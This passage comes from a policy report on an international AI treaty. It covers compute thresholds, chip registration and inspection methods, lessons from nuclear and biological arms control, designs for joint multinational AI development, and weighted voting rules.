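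The restrictions would cover research into better ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread training across distant sites, and more efficient chips. Members could still work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling. Each government would set up an agency to tell researchers what was off-limits and to punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that only a few hundred people are critical to building frontier models.

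If someone produced credible evidence of a hidden project, the coalition could order a challenge inspection, and the host government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each country would accept at most 20 such inspections a year. The draft also permits members to sabotage or bomb a project as a last resort, but the shutdown clause would forbid this.

This would happen in stages. In one possible sequence, the United States and China would begin by promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections, and by starting work on verification. They would then open secure lines between officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most important systems, and warn each other before large training runs. Next they would negotiate the limits and test the inspections on each other, and the full agreement would take effect only after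 that. Nuclear arms control followed a similar order, with hotlines and notifications coming before deep cuts. This sequence also lets governments that reject a halt take useful early steps.

The draft has serious weaknesses, most of which Scher and colleagues discuss. The plan depends on AI continuing to need large numbers of specialised chips. A country that broke out of the agreement could move quickly because the chips would still exist, whereas destroying the chips might delay it by a decade. A small team working on an unfamiliar approach might go unnoticed. States outside the coalition could also continue their research, which MIRI acknowledges would make smaller clusters a concern for members. However, it expects that a country with few chips would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage.

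The draft focuses on training because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption had become doubtful by May 2026, when METR was testing a model that could complete two-day software tasks. An agreement signed now would also have to provide for monitoring what existing models do, which the draft describes as much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one.

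### Objections to the draft

Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would halt some useful work, and many people will object to it for that reason. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the loss. They also say that companies could go on selling the models they have, and that the technical body could exempt safe projects such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above the limit.

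The exemptions would preserve most current uses of AI, but not the possible benefits of better general-purpose models. If such a model could have found a treatment that specialised tools missed, the halt would leave patients without it. Whether that is acceptable depends mainly on how likely one thinks extinction is, and a reader who puts the risk at one in a thousand will reasonably want something milder. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they prefer an open-ended halt because leaders could end it early if safety research went well, whereas a short pause might expire before the problem was solved. Some AI companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI do the safety research. The draft argues that early systems may be too weak or unreliable for this, while stronger ones would pose the danger the research was meant to prevent.

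The draft would also require intrusive surveillance. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, but argue that an uncontrolled race is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They would limit abuse by defining the inspectors' powers narrowly, sharing control among several countries and publishing what inspectors do. As precedents, they cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses, which can't operate without a government inspector present.

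These precedents are convincing for data centres, which are industrial sites that few people own, but much less so for monitoring people. Meat inspectors, for example, do not record where a butcher's former colleagues now work. The draft's closest precedent for monitoring scientists is a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons researchers in peaceful jobs, but it relied on paying them. A coalition could start with such payments, and require a court's permission before officials monitored any individual. It should also reconsider letting American and Chinese officials conduct the interviews, since a researcher in a small country might have good reason to fear either.

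### The smallest cluster and the longest interval

How quickly a cluster can cross the limit determines whether the coalition needs to register clusters as small as 16 chips and how often inspectors should visit. An H100 chip can perform almost 10¹⁵ operations (FLOP) a second at 16-bit precision, a common setting for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a developer might get 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second from each. A thousand of them would then perform 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days, while 16 would need about five years.

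The last column below shows how long each cluster would take to match a 10²⁴ FLOP model after algorithms had improved threefold a year for two years.

| H100 chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to match a 10²⁴ FLOP model two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 46 minutes |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 8 hours |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 3 days |
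| 100 | 3 days | 289 days | 32 days |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 200 days |

Scher and colleagues assume that developers would use less precise arithmetic, which is faster. By their figures, 1,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in only 12 days, and 16 chips would take two years. A coalition should plan for the faster rate, since a government that decided to cheat would use the best method available.

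Members can choose the smallest cluster to register by deciding how long an unregistered one should take to cross the limit. If they want it to take at least a year, clusters of up to 79 chips can go unregistered under the table's assumptions (10²⁴ divided by 4 × 10¹⁴ and by the 31.6 million seconds in a year). If they want it to take at least five years, the maximum is 16 chips. But if algorithms keep improving threefold a year, then after about 18 months a 16-chip cluster could do in one year what now takes it five. The register and the research restrictions therefore depend on each other. Without the restrictions, members would have to keep extending the register to ever smaller clusters.

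Inspectors have to visit a registered cluster more often than the time it needs to cross the limit. If they visited a 1,000-chip cluster once a month, they might arrive just after a forbidden model was finished. They might still find evidence in the records, but the model would already exist. Visits every two weeks would give them about two chances to stop the model if it was trained at the slower rate, and barely one at the faster rate. A 100,000-chip cluster could finish in less than a day, so only continuous monitoring would work there. Occasional visits make sense mainly for clusters of a hundred chips or fewer.

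Nuclear inspectors use a similar calculation. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material a state would need to make a bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Its inspectors aim to detect the loss of that much material within about a month if it is ready for weapons use. They allow three months for material in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium, because a state would need longer to turn these into a bomb.

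The AI equivalent of a significant quantity would not stay the same for long. Critics have argued for decades that a skilled designer needs much less than 8 kilograms of plutonium, yet the IAEA has kept its figure. An AI coalition would have to revise its thresholds faster. In an emergency, the draft would let the head of the technical body lower them immediately for 30 days. Members could also agree in advance on an annual reduction that takes effect unless they vote to stop it.

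### How inspectors could check

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 specialists, divide the task of checking limits into four questions: whether the computing a member reported happened as described, whether it followed the rules, whether the registered chips did anything else, and whether there are large unregistered clusters. A member can cheat by getting past just one of these checks, so the system is about as good as the weakest of them.

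Their study proposes six largely independent "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip keeps a signed record of what it ran | Limited versions exist, but need years of work to withstand a hostile government |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined sample the data passing between chips | Needs development, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
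| Physical sensors | Meters record power use and other signals, and trusted computers compare them with the reported work | Needs development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Usable now, with uncertain reliability |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their accounts | Usable now, with uncertain reliability |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies, intercepted signals and cyber operations | In use, but other members can't easily check the findings |

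Inspectors would begin by counting chips. They could count new chips with existing methods, because nearly all of them pass through TSMC's factories and use high-bandwidth memory that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. Existing chips are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect governments to trace many of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. A government that held even a tenth of those in one place could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours.

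The next step is to find the buildings. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably show data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because their cooling towers are unusual for a building of that size. In one test, a program examining satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and at 100 nothing distinctive is visible from above. Electricity records also help much more with large sites than with small ones. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study of public images, so intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

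A site with 10,000 chips, about the smallest that satellites reliably find, would need roughly eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, 29 days to reach 10²⁵ and three days to reach 10²⁴. A coalition that adopted one of the higher limits could therefore rely largely on satellites to find hidden sites. MIRI's limit would also require sales records, domestic police work and informants, because its smallest registered cluster is about 600 times smaller than anything satellites can reliably find. This is a strong argument for starting with a high limit and lowering it as the register fills up. However, the high limit might already be too dangerous, and nobody can yet show that it isn't.

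Once inspectors have found a cluster, they need to know what it computes. Suppose an operator reports that it used 5,000 chips throughout March to answer customers' questions with an existing model. Inspectors could rerun a random sample of that work on computers they trust and compare the answers. They could then estimate how much electricity and time all the reported work should have taken. If that is only 60% of what the cluster used, the operator would need to account for the rest. Operators could also connect their chips with slower cables, since training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering questions does. Existing models could still run, but large-scale training would be impractical, at least with the methods of 2025.

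Researchers are now building parts of such a system. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200 during training, ordinary use of a model and work unrelated to AI. The tests included training hidden within reported use. This is the right kind of experiment, but it tested only one chip, and a data center can hold 100,000. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a design for recording everything that passes between a cluster and the outside world, so that inspectors would not have to attach a device to every chip. The records would provide evidence for later checks, but finding unregistered chips would require other methods.

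Experts disagree about the security features built into chips. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes protected areas of a chip that can prove which model produced an answer. It rates them as "near-term" because suppliers already sell the hardware and cloud companies could adapt their services within two or three years if a regulator required it. Baker and colleagues are more pessimistic. They note that low-budget researchers have repeatedly broken the security of leading companies' hardware, and that replacing four million H100s with safer chips would cost about $120 billion. The two assessments are compatible if *Beyond Training* is describing a regulator supervising its own companies, and Baker and colleagues are describing a government checking a rival that controls the chips and perhaps the factory. A treaty between the United States and China has to work in the second case, which is harder.

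In the meantime, inspectors can visit in person. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable" but notes that it needs many staff and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding kind of audit, in which inspectors arrive at short notice and take sample chips apart, is not yet feasible. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, MIRI's draft would require the owner to switch it off until they could. This would give owners and governments a strong reason to pay for better methods.

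People who work in a data centre or laboratory may notice what instruments miss. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not including Microsoft staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out others, such as construction and maintenance workers. Inspectors could meet employees regularly in person, so that a government could not easily stop a worried engineer from speaking. MIRI's draft would add asylum for whistleblowers and their families. But there may be fewer potential witnesses as AI takes over more of the work. Baker and colleagues say better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but advise against developing them because governments could easily abuse them.

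Companies and armies will not let inspectors examine their computers unless they can protect their secrets. A developer's model weights may be worth billions, and an inspector could be a spy. One solution is a small data centre that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply and secure the machines so that they could trust the results. The developer would bring in its model and control everything that left the building, allowing out only a short answer such as "complies" or "does not comply". Nobody has yet built such a centre for a treaty. On a smaller scale, the UK AI Security Institute has tested a similar idea with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using confidential computing, which lets an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights.

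Governments may worry more about disclosing where their data centres are, since the register would also be a list of targets. Baker and colleagues answer that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. But both countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which many coalition members do not have. After Iran's attacks on Amazon's sites in 2026, a Gulf state would reasonably want the non-aggression commitment to take effect before it shared the locations of its data centres.

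MIRI's draft would allow lighter inspection, with fewer foreign visitors, at sensitive sites such as military and intelligence data centres. Some such concession is probably necessary, but rivals will worry most about these sites. A better agreement might let each government name a small number of them, but cap the number of chips at each and require inspectors to count every chip that enters or leaves.

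### Inspection in earlier treaties

Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq that they could miss a weapons programme by checking only what a government declares. Iraq had joined the NPT, and throughout the 1980s the IAEA regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq declared. Those checks were accurate, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb, some of it in buildings at the site they had been visiting.

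The IAEA then changed its methods. In 1992 its board reaffirmed that inspectors could demand access to undeclared sites. Inspectors began using intelligence from member states and wiping surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material. The Model Additional Protocol of 1997 requires states that accept it to report much more about their nuclear industry and admit inspectors to more places at short notice. More than 140 states have brought such protocols into force, but they are voluntary, and Iran stopped applying its own in 2021. An AI coalition should make the equivalent powers compulsory from the start, because a government is least likely to grant them once it has something to hide. The coalition would also have no equivalent of surface wipes, because a finished training run leaves no physical residue to sample.

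The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspectors on their territory in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. For 13 years, each could station inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The inspectors could weigh large vehicles as they left and x-ray some of them, but could not enter the factory. By 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The START I treaty, signed that year, added hundreds of inspections in its first few years, and each side shared nearly all the data that its missiles transmitted during test flights. Although each country expected the other to cheat, they were able to verify deep cuts because both had the same rights and neither had to reveal how its weapons worked.

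Their experience applies best to chip production, because inspectors can count what leaves a chip factory, just as they can at a missile factory. It applies less well to data centres, because the same chip can do both permitted and forbidden work, whereas a missile of a banned type is illegal wherever it is. The INF Treaty also shows why inspections should not expire before the limits do. Its inspections ended in 2001, as planned, while the limits remained. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

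The Biological Weapons Convention is the most worrying precedent. It took effect in 1975 and bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it did not provide for inspectors. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

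This history weakens the hope that large secret projects will leak. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, many more than any AI laboratory's research staff, and its full extent stayed hidden for well over a decade. It was the worst case, because informants in a closed dictatorship had no reward and no safe way to come forward. A coalition that offered both might learn more. But it would be unwise to rely mainly on interviews and whistleblowers in a country where speaking to a foreigner can mean prison.

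Restrictions on AI research would resemble the Biological Weapons Convention more than the missile treaties, because a laboratory that can make vaccines can also make weapons, and a programmer who can improve a medical model can also improve a general one. The convention does not provide for inspectors, and they might not have been able to tell the difference anyway. American officials gave this as one reason for rejecting the 2001 plan to add inspections, along with the risk to companies' secrets. A coalition should therefore begin by restricting research that leaves evidence, such as published papers, funded projects and experiments large enough to need registered chips. It could discourage other research through professional norms and well-paid alternative work, but it should not assume that a few people working on ordinary computers are obeying a ban.

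## Building AI jointly

A coalition that limits what companies and governments may train still has to decide whether to train anything itself. The usual argument for doing so is that members could share the huge cost of training a frontier model, which is the same whether the model serves one country or thirty. A joint project would also give members some control over the model and access that neither the US nor China could cut off. Some people want to go further and replace the competing projects with a single one so that nobody has to race.

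### Three designs

A coalition could set up a safety research laboratory, a shared developer that competes with other frontier AI developers, or the only developer allowed to build the most advanced AI.

A safety laboratory would study how to test and control AI, and publish most of what it learned. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) proposed an international network of non-profit laboratories to research safe AI systems that could help protect people from rogue ones. A network is safer than a single institute because if one laboratory lost control of a system or fell under one government's influence, the others could still respond. But a laboratory can't use a two-year-old model to defend people against the newest AI, so it would have to obtain frontier models from companies or build its own. If it built its own, it would start to look like a frontier developer.

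A shared developer would train general-purpose models for its members and try to keep up with the American and Chinese companies. Members would own useful models, but would have to pay for new ones every year or two as the frontier advanced. The design also conflicts with limits on training. A coalition could not train a frontier model if it adopted one of the treaty proposals described earlier, which would ban training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of what OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022.

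In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else, though companies could still build narrow systems for particular tasks. Members would share the benefits of the consortium's work. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis did not try to explain how to get governments to accept the moratorium or how governments would enforce it.

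### The Oxford blueprint

The most detailed plan for a shared developer is *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025), written by 29 researchers, including Bengio, and published by Oxford's AI governance initiative in November 2025. The researchers argue that middle powers should build AI in partnership because the alternatives would leave them dependent or weak. If they adopt American or Chinese AI, the supplier can copy their data, raise the price or withdraw the service, but if they refuse it, they fall behind economically and militarily. Free models with published weights help for now, but the researchers expect governments to stop their release once the models become dangerous enough to matter for national security. A national champion in each country would duplicate costs and probably still lag.

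It would start with little computing power. In October 2025, the recorded clusters in the G7 countries other than the United States had capacity equal to 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States and 231,000 in China. The gap is real, even though the records are far from complete. The blueprint relies on new European sites to narrow it, especially five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027.

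If each of those chips did as much useful work as the H100s in the earlier calculations (4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second), all 500,000 would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 58 days. One gigafactory alone would need over nine months. Members would therefore want to link the sites, which slows training. Belfield, whose proposal comes later in this section, cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train across separate sites. With the same slowdown, the joint run would take between 100 and 130 days, which is still practical. However, five gigafactories are very unlikely to be running by the end of 2027, because the EU opened its call for projects only in July 2026, according to Euronews' *L'UE lance un appel à projet pour sept gigafactories d'IA* (2026).

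The talent estimate overstates the talent available to the partnership. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers on Google Scholar work in or come from countries other than the United States and China. This counts a French engineer who has spent twenty years in California as French talent. The partnership would have to persuade such people to leave by offering high salaries, enough chips and a project that answers to democracies. Some would surely come, but citations reflect past research, and the most-cited researchers may not be among the few hundred people who know how to run a frontier training project today.

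Data is a smaller obstacle. Most of what developers train on is already public, and the main expense is paying experts to write, label and check examples. Members could share that cost and add material that Silicon Valley companies can't easily get, such as public records and industrial data.

The blueprint's projections of hardware and training costs are as follows.

| Year | Largest training run | Leading cluster |
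|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

These figures extrapolate past growth from two systems built by Elon Musk's company xAI. They exclude researchers' pay and cover only one training run and one cluster, although a leading company may pay for several in a year, along with many failed experiments. Other forecasts are much higher. The blueprint notes that Amodei expected single runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, four to nine times its own figure.

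Company budgets are larger still. In February 2026, Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, between $175 billion and $185 billion. The blueprint's leading cluster for 2026 would cost about 3% of Amazon's total. The comparison is somewhat unfair because most of the companies' spending goes to serving customers (and, at Amazon, to warehouses), while the blueprint deliberately excludes the cost of running models for the public. Staying at the frontier by buying one leading cluster a year from 2026 through 2028 would cost about $37 billion, or $12 billion a year, before salaries. A group that included Germany, Japan, France and Britain could afford this, but the annual cost is several times CERN's budget and would keep growing.

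The proposed governance is sensible but unfinished. A few core sites would bring enough researchers together, while computing could be more spread out. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff and receive licences in return. Governments would supervise, and appointed managers would run the project without waiting for consensus on every decision. The founding members would have to settle the rest, including whether to publish the models. They would also need a way to protect joint trade secrets. Frontier developers rely on these more than on patents, and an employee can take them home.

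The plan depends most heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the United States will keep selling advanced chips to a project meant to reduce dependence on it. The blueprint acknowledges this in a note and says that removing the dependence would require a parallel investment in chipmaking. The second is that clever research can replace some of the spending. The blueprint cites DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which did well with less money, but it describes their models as performing below the frontier, so they are good evidence that a cheaper project can follow closely but weaker evidence that it can lead.

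It might be enough for a partnership to stay close behind the frontier. With a model six months behind the best, it could keep its hospitals and ministries running through a dispute with a supplier, and it could negotiate harder because everyone would know this. As Abecassis and colleagues accept, a model short of the frontier would not remove the danger of dependency, but it would make the threat of a cut-off much less frightening. Even a project that failed would leave behind data centres and trained staff.

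### Macron's proposal and the European laboratory

French president Emmanuel Macron made a similar proposal to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. ДУМА's *Макрон призова за алтернативен изкуствен интелект* (2026) reports that he called on countries that refuse to be "vassals" of either great power to pool their computing power and investment to build and share an open frontier model. It was his last speech to the Assembly as president, so he had little time left to pursue the idea.

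The most concrete step since then came on 2 December, when seven European countries launched EFAI, a non-profit research laboratory, in Paris. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected opening in the second quarter of 2027, around the time Macron leaves office. The laboratory shares the aim of relying less on American and Chinese suppliers, but it is much smaller and was not presented as the worldwide coalition Macron had described.

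Private partners have committed €800 million to EFAI over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), and governments will add time on public computers. The private money comes to €160 million a year, about a third of what xAI's Grok 4 cost to train. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an automated summary of a French news report, reports 100 million chip-hours of computing time a year. If that is right, it equals about 11,400 chips running continuously. If these were H100s, they could perform roughly 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, enough to train seven models on the scale of GPT-4 but only one at the lower end of the range Belfield expected for frontier models in 2025.

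EFAI could not win by scale, but its plans don't seem to require it to. It will study new designs, such as models of the physical world. If one of them worked much better than today's language models, Europe would gain a great deal for a modest price. If none did, Europe would still have a good public laboratory, though not a substitute for American AI.

Ownership will matter as much as size. The blueprint advises a partnership against using computers owned by foreign companies, which can cut off access or tamper with the system. *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that France's AI plans rest partly on up to €75 billion of data centres from SoftBank, a Japanese investor. This would be less worrying if Japan joined the project, but governments would still need a contract giving the joint project priority when chips ran short.

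### Belfield's four institutions

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, would have the United States lead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes four institutions that reinforce one another:

1. National regulators would require developers to report large training runs in advance, assess their risks and submit the finished models for testing.
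2. An International AI Agency would align these national rules, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits.
3. A Secure Chips Agreement would allow a state to import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified its regulation.
4. A partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and leading companies would train frontier models.

Companies and states would have a reason to comply with the scheme, since a company that evaded its regulator or a state that rejected the agency would lose access to chips. The partnership would begin with a pilot. Members would order the next generation of chips in advance, build one cluster in the United States and train one model, then decide whether to pay for a larger one. They could stop after any stage, so nobody would have to commit hundreds of billions of dollars at the start.

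Belfield ranks this partnership against a private project and a purely national one on seven tests, with 1 as the best.

| Test | Private | National | US-led allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate: people widely accept it as fair | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure: thieves can't take the model | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe: nobody deploys a system before proving it safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial: it doesn't drive a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
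| Peaceful: it is unlikely to provoke a war | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse: its owners can't easily turn it on others | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible: it could really happen | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The tests are useful for judging any joint project, but the rankings are one researcher's judgement. They are also relative, so ranking first for peacefulness means only that the allied project looks less threatening than an American one. Belfield's reason is that a government would struggle to prepare a surprise attack in secret if it first had to persuade its allies and several companies. This is plausible, but China would still be outside the project, without the best chips, and might not be much reassured. The allied project also ranks last on feasibility, and its six good rankings would not help if it never started.

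The weak point for allies is control, because Belfield expects the American government to consult them and then decide, much as it does in the F-35 fighter programme. Partners in that programme, which became notorious for delays and overruns, received work and access according to what they paid. Allies would help pay for a system on American soil that an American president could withhold, and many of them want to escape that kind of dependence. Belfield thinks they have some leverage because they could build their own project with Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from France, Canada and Scandinavia, though East Asia's reliance on American protection weakens the threat.

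The scheme could also become the single permitted developer without anyone voting for it. At a later stage, chipmakers would sell the most advanced chips first, and perhaps only, to the partnership. Private companies could continue developing AI, but not at the frontier. A coalition that adopts the scheme should require a separate treaty decision before that stage.

### Lessons from CERN and ITER

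Advocates of joint development often ask for a "CERN for AI". Twelve European countries founded CERN near Geneva in 1954, because particle accelerators had become too expensive for any of them to build alone. Its convention rules out work for military purposes and requires the laboratory to publish its results. Each member pays according to its national income, so governments don't have to renegotiate their shares every time they want a new machine. The arrangement has lasted for seventy years. CERN also produced the World Wide Web and gave away the software in 1993.

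CERN could share its research openly with little risk because learning about a new particle before its neighbours gave a member prestige but no weapon. Even so, CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine. Belfield considers CERN a seriously flawed comparison for frontier AI, which has obvious military uses and attracts spies, and rejects a joint American and Chinese project for that reason. The CERN model suits a safety laboratory much better. Such a laboratory could publish its testing methods, accept scientists from rival countries for at least part of its work, and copy CERN's funding rule unchanged.

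ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, shows how a joint project can go wrong even when the members agree on the goal. The European Union, the United States, Russia, China, India, Japan and South Korea signed the agreement in 2006. Each wanted its industry to learn how to build a reactor, so they agreed to supply most of the machine as finished parts instead of money. South Korean and European manufacturers, for example, split the work of making the nine sections of the steel chamber that will hold the hot fuel. When the first sections arrived, their edges did not match closely enough to weld as planned, and the repairs took years. ITER's managers once hoped to start operating the reactor in 2016. In 2024 they moved the start of research to 2034 and said the delay would cost another €5 billion.

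The blueprint lists ITER among its precedents and warns against weak coordination, yet it would also let members contribute in kind. That could repeat ITER's mistake if each government insisted on hosting a data centre and buying chips from its favourite supplier. An AI project can tolerate less delay than ITER, because a model that is two years late is obsolete, while a fusion reactor that is eighteen years late can still be the best in the world. A joint developer should therefore collect cash under a formula like CERN's and let its managers buy and build where it is cheapest and safest. Parliaments prefer to pay for jobs at home, so members could divide work that can be done separately, such as collecting data in their own languages or testing finished models, but they should not divide the training run.

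### Objections to a joint project

The most common objection is that a joint project would add another competitor to the AI race. Companies that feared the new rival might cut more corners, and the United States and China would have another programme to watch. European leaders have done little to ease this worry. When eight large companies promised in December to work together on AI, Macron said Europeans could "win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

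Abecassis and colleagues answer that a public partnership would not have to chase profits or market share, and that it could attract scarce researchers by behaving responsibly, which would push companies to do the same. But several frontier companies also began with unusually strong safety promises, and competition weakened some of those promises. The better reply is that the project could accept limits its rivals don't. Members could publish the size of each planned run, admit American and Chinese inspectors, and promise not to exceed the largest model already in use elsewhere. The project would then follow the frontier without pushing it forward. It would give up any hope of leading, but most members want a secure supply more than they want to lead.

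Concentration of power is a more serious problem for the proposal to permit only one developer. Whoever controlled that developer would face no competitor, and if its only training method had a hidden flaw, no other laboratory would be likely to find it. Belfield concedes that moving from about four frontier projects to one would concentrate power further, but replies that rising costs are already concentrating it and that several governments would at least watch one another. This oversight works only if each government can stop the project, because a country that only receives reports would learn of a seizure of power without being able to prevent it. Bengio's network offers more protection because it keeps several teams under separate control, but it then has to stop those teams from competing.

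The danger of releasing harmful models applies most directly to Macron's proposal. Nobody can recall published weights, so every country would keep its access, as would any terrorists who had downloaded them. Supporters can reply that comparable open models usually appear within months. This supports publishing a model that adds little to what is already available, but not one at the frontier, where the joint project might be the first to give everyone a dangerous ability. A practical rule would be to run the newest model only on guarded computers and publish its weights later if independent tests found that they gave attackers no important new help.

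Guarding model weights would be difficult in an international project, since each new member brings more people whom a spy could recruit. RAND defines five levels of AI security, and the top two are meant to stop hostile governments. When Belfield wrote, no AI company had reached even the third. The upper levels would mean windowless rooms, no personal phones, and questions about employees' finances and private lives. Many scientists would refuse to work like that, and the blueprint is meant to attract people who dislike secrecy. A coalition could partly solve this by keeping an open safety laboratory separate from the small, closed team that handled the most capable weights.

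The open laboratory is also the part to build first. It doesn't require a ban, a lead over anyone or permission from the United States or China, and its methods would help inspectors check everyone else. It mainly needs access to frontier models, which members that host developers could guarantee as one of the benefits they owe the other members. A shared developer could follow once the members had agreed on limits that also applied to it. Restricting development to a single permitted developer should wait until the United States and China have both accepted the ban and inspectors can enforce it, because a monopoly that covered only the coalition's members would leave everyone else free to keep racing.

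## Who decides, and who can block

A coalition that can switch off data centres, change training limits or run its own AI developer needs a rule for making those decisions. The rule also determines who can block a decision, which strong states usually care about more than who makes it.

### Four voting rules

Under consensus, a decision passes if no member objects. Governments readily join bodies that use this rule because other members can't outvote them. But one dispute can block an entire agreement, as the dispute between the United States and Iran did at the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

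Majority voting is faster and treats states as equals, though not their citizens, since Tuvalu's 10,000 people would have the same vote as India's 1.4 billion. It is also likely to drive away the strongest members, because neither the United States nor China would let a majority made up of states with few chips decide which AI models it may train.

Weighted voting gives more votes to members that pay more or use more. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the United States has about 16.5% of the votes, and the most important decisions need 85%, so it can block them alone. A formal veto lets named states block decisions regardless of what they contribute. The UN Charter gives one to the Security Council's five permanent members, and MIRI's draft treaty would give one to the United States and China. Both rules keep strong states in the organization, but make it very hard to act against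 them.

International organisations at first required unanimity, according to *lit review of some international organisations*. Technical unions turned to majority voting in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and commodity organisations tried weighted voting after the First World War. After the Second World War, the IMF and the World Bank adopted weighted voting, while most of the UN used majority voting. Developing countries campaigned against weighted voting in the 1960s and 1970s, and would probably object to it again in an AI coalition.

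### Votes and influence

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. Suppose A, B, C and D hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the votes, and a decision needs two-thirds. A can block any decision alone, because the others hold only 60% between them. A and B together hold 70%, so they can pass a decision even if C and D both oppose it.

| Members in favour | Votes | Members the decision could not lose |
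|---|---|---|
| A, B | 70% | A, B |
| A, B, C | 90% | A, B |
| A, B, D | 80% | A, B |
| A, C, D | 70% | A, C, D |
| A, B, C, D | 100% | A |

A is essential in all five cases, B in three, and C and D in one each. Political scientists call this count the Banzhaf index. C therefore has no more influence than D, even though it has twice the votes and may pay twice as much for them.

The obvious fixes can create new problems. If decisions needed only a simple majority, B, C and D could outvote A, which might then leave. If the members capped A at 33% and divided the rest in proportion, B would rise to 33.5%. This would remove A's veto but accidentally give B one, since the other three would together fall just short of two-thirds.

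Adding a second test, that three of the four members must agree, works better. A would keep its veto, but A and B would need the support of C or D, so C and D could block a decision together. The European Union uses a similar double test for most of its laws, which need the support of at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the population. The drawback is more bargaining before each vote.

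### The Baruch Plan

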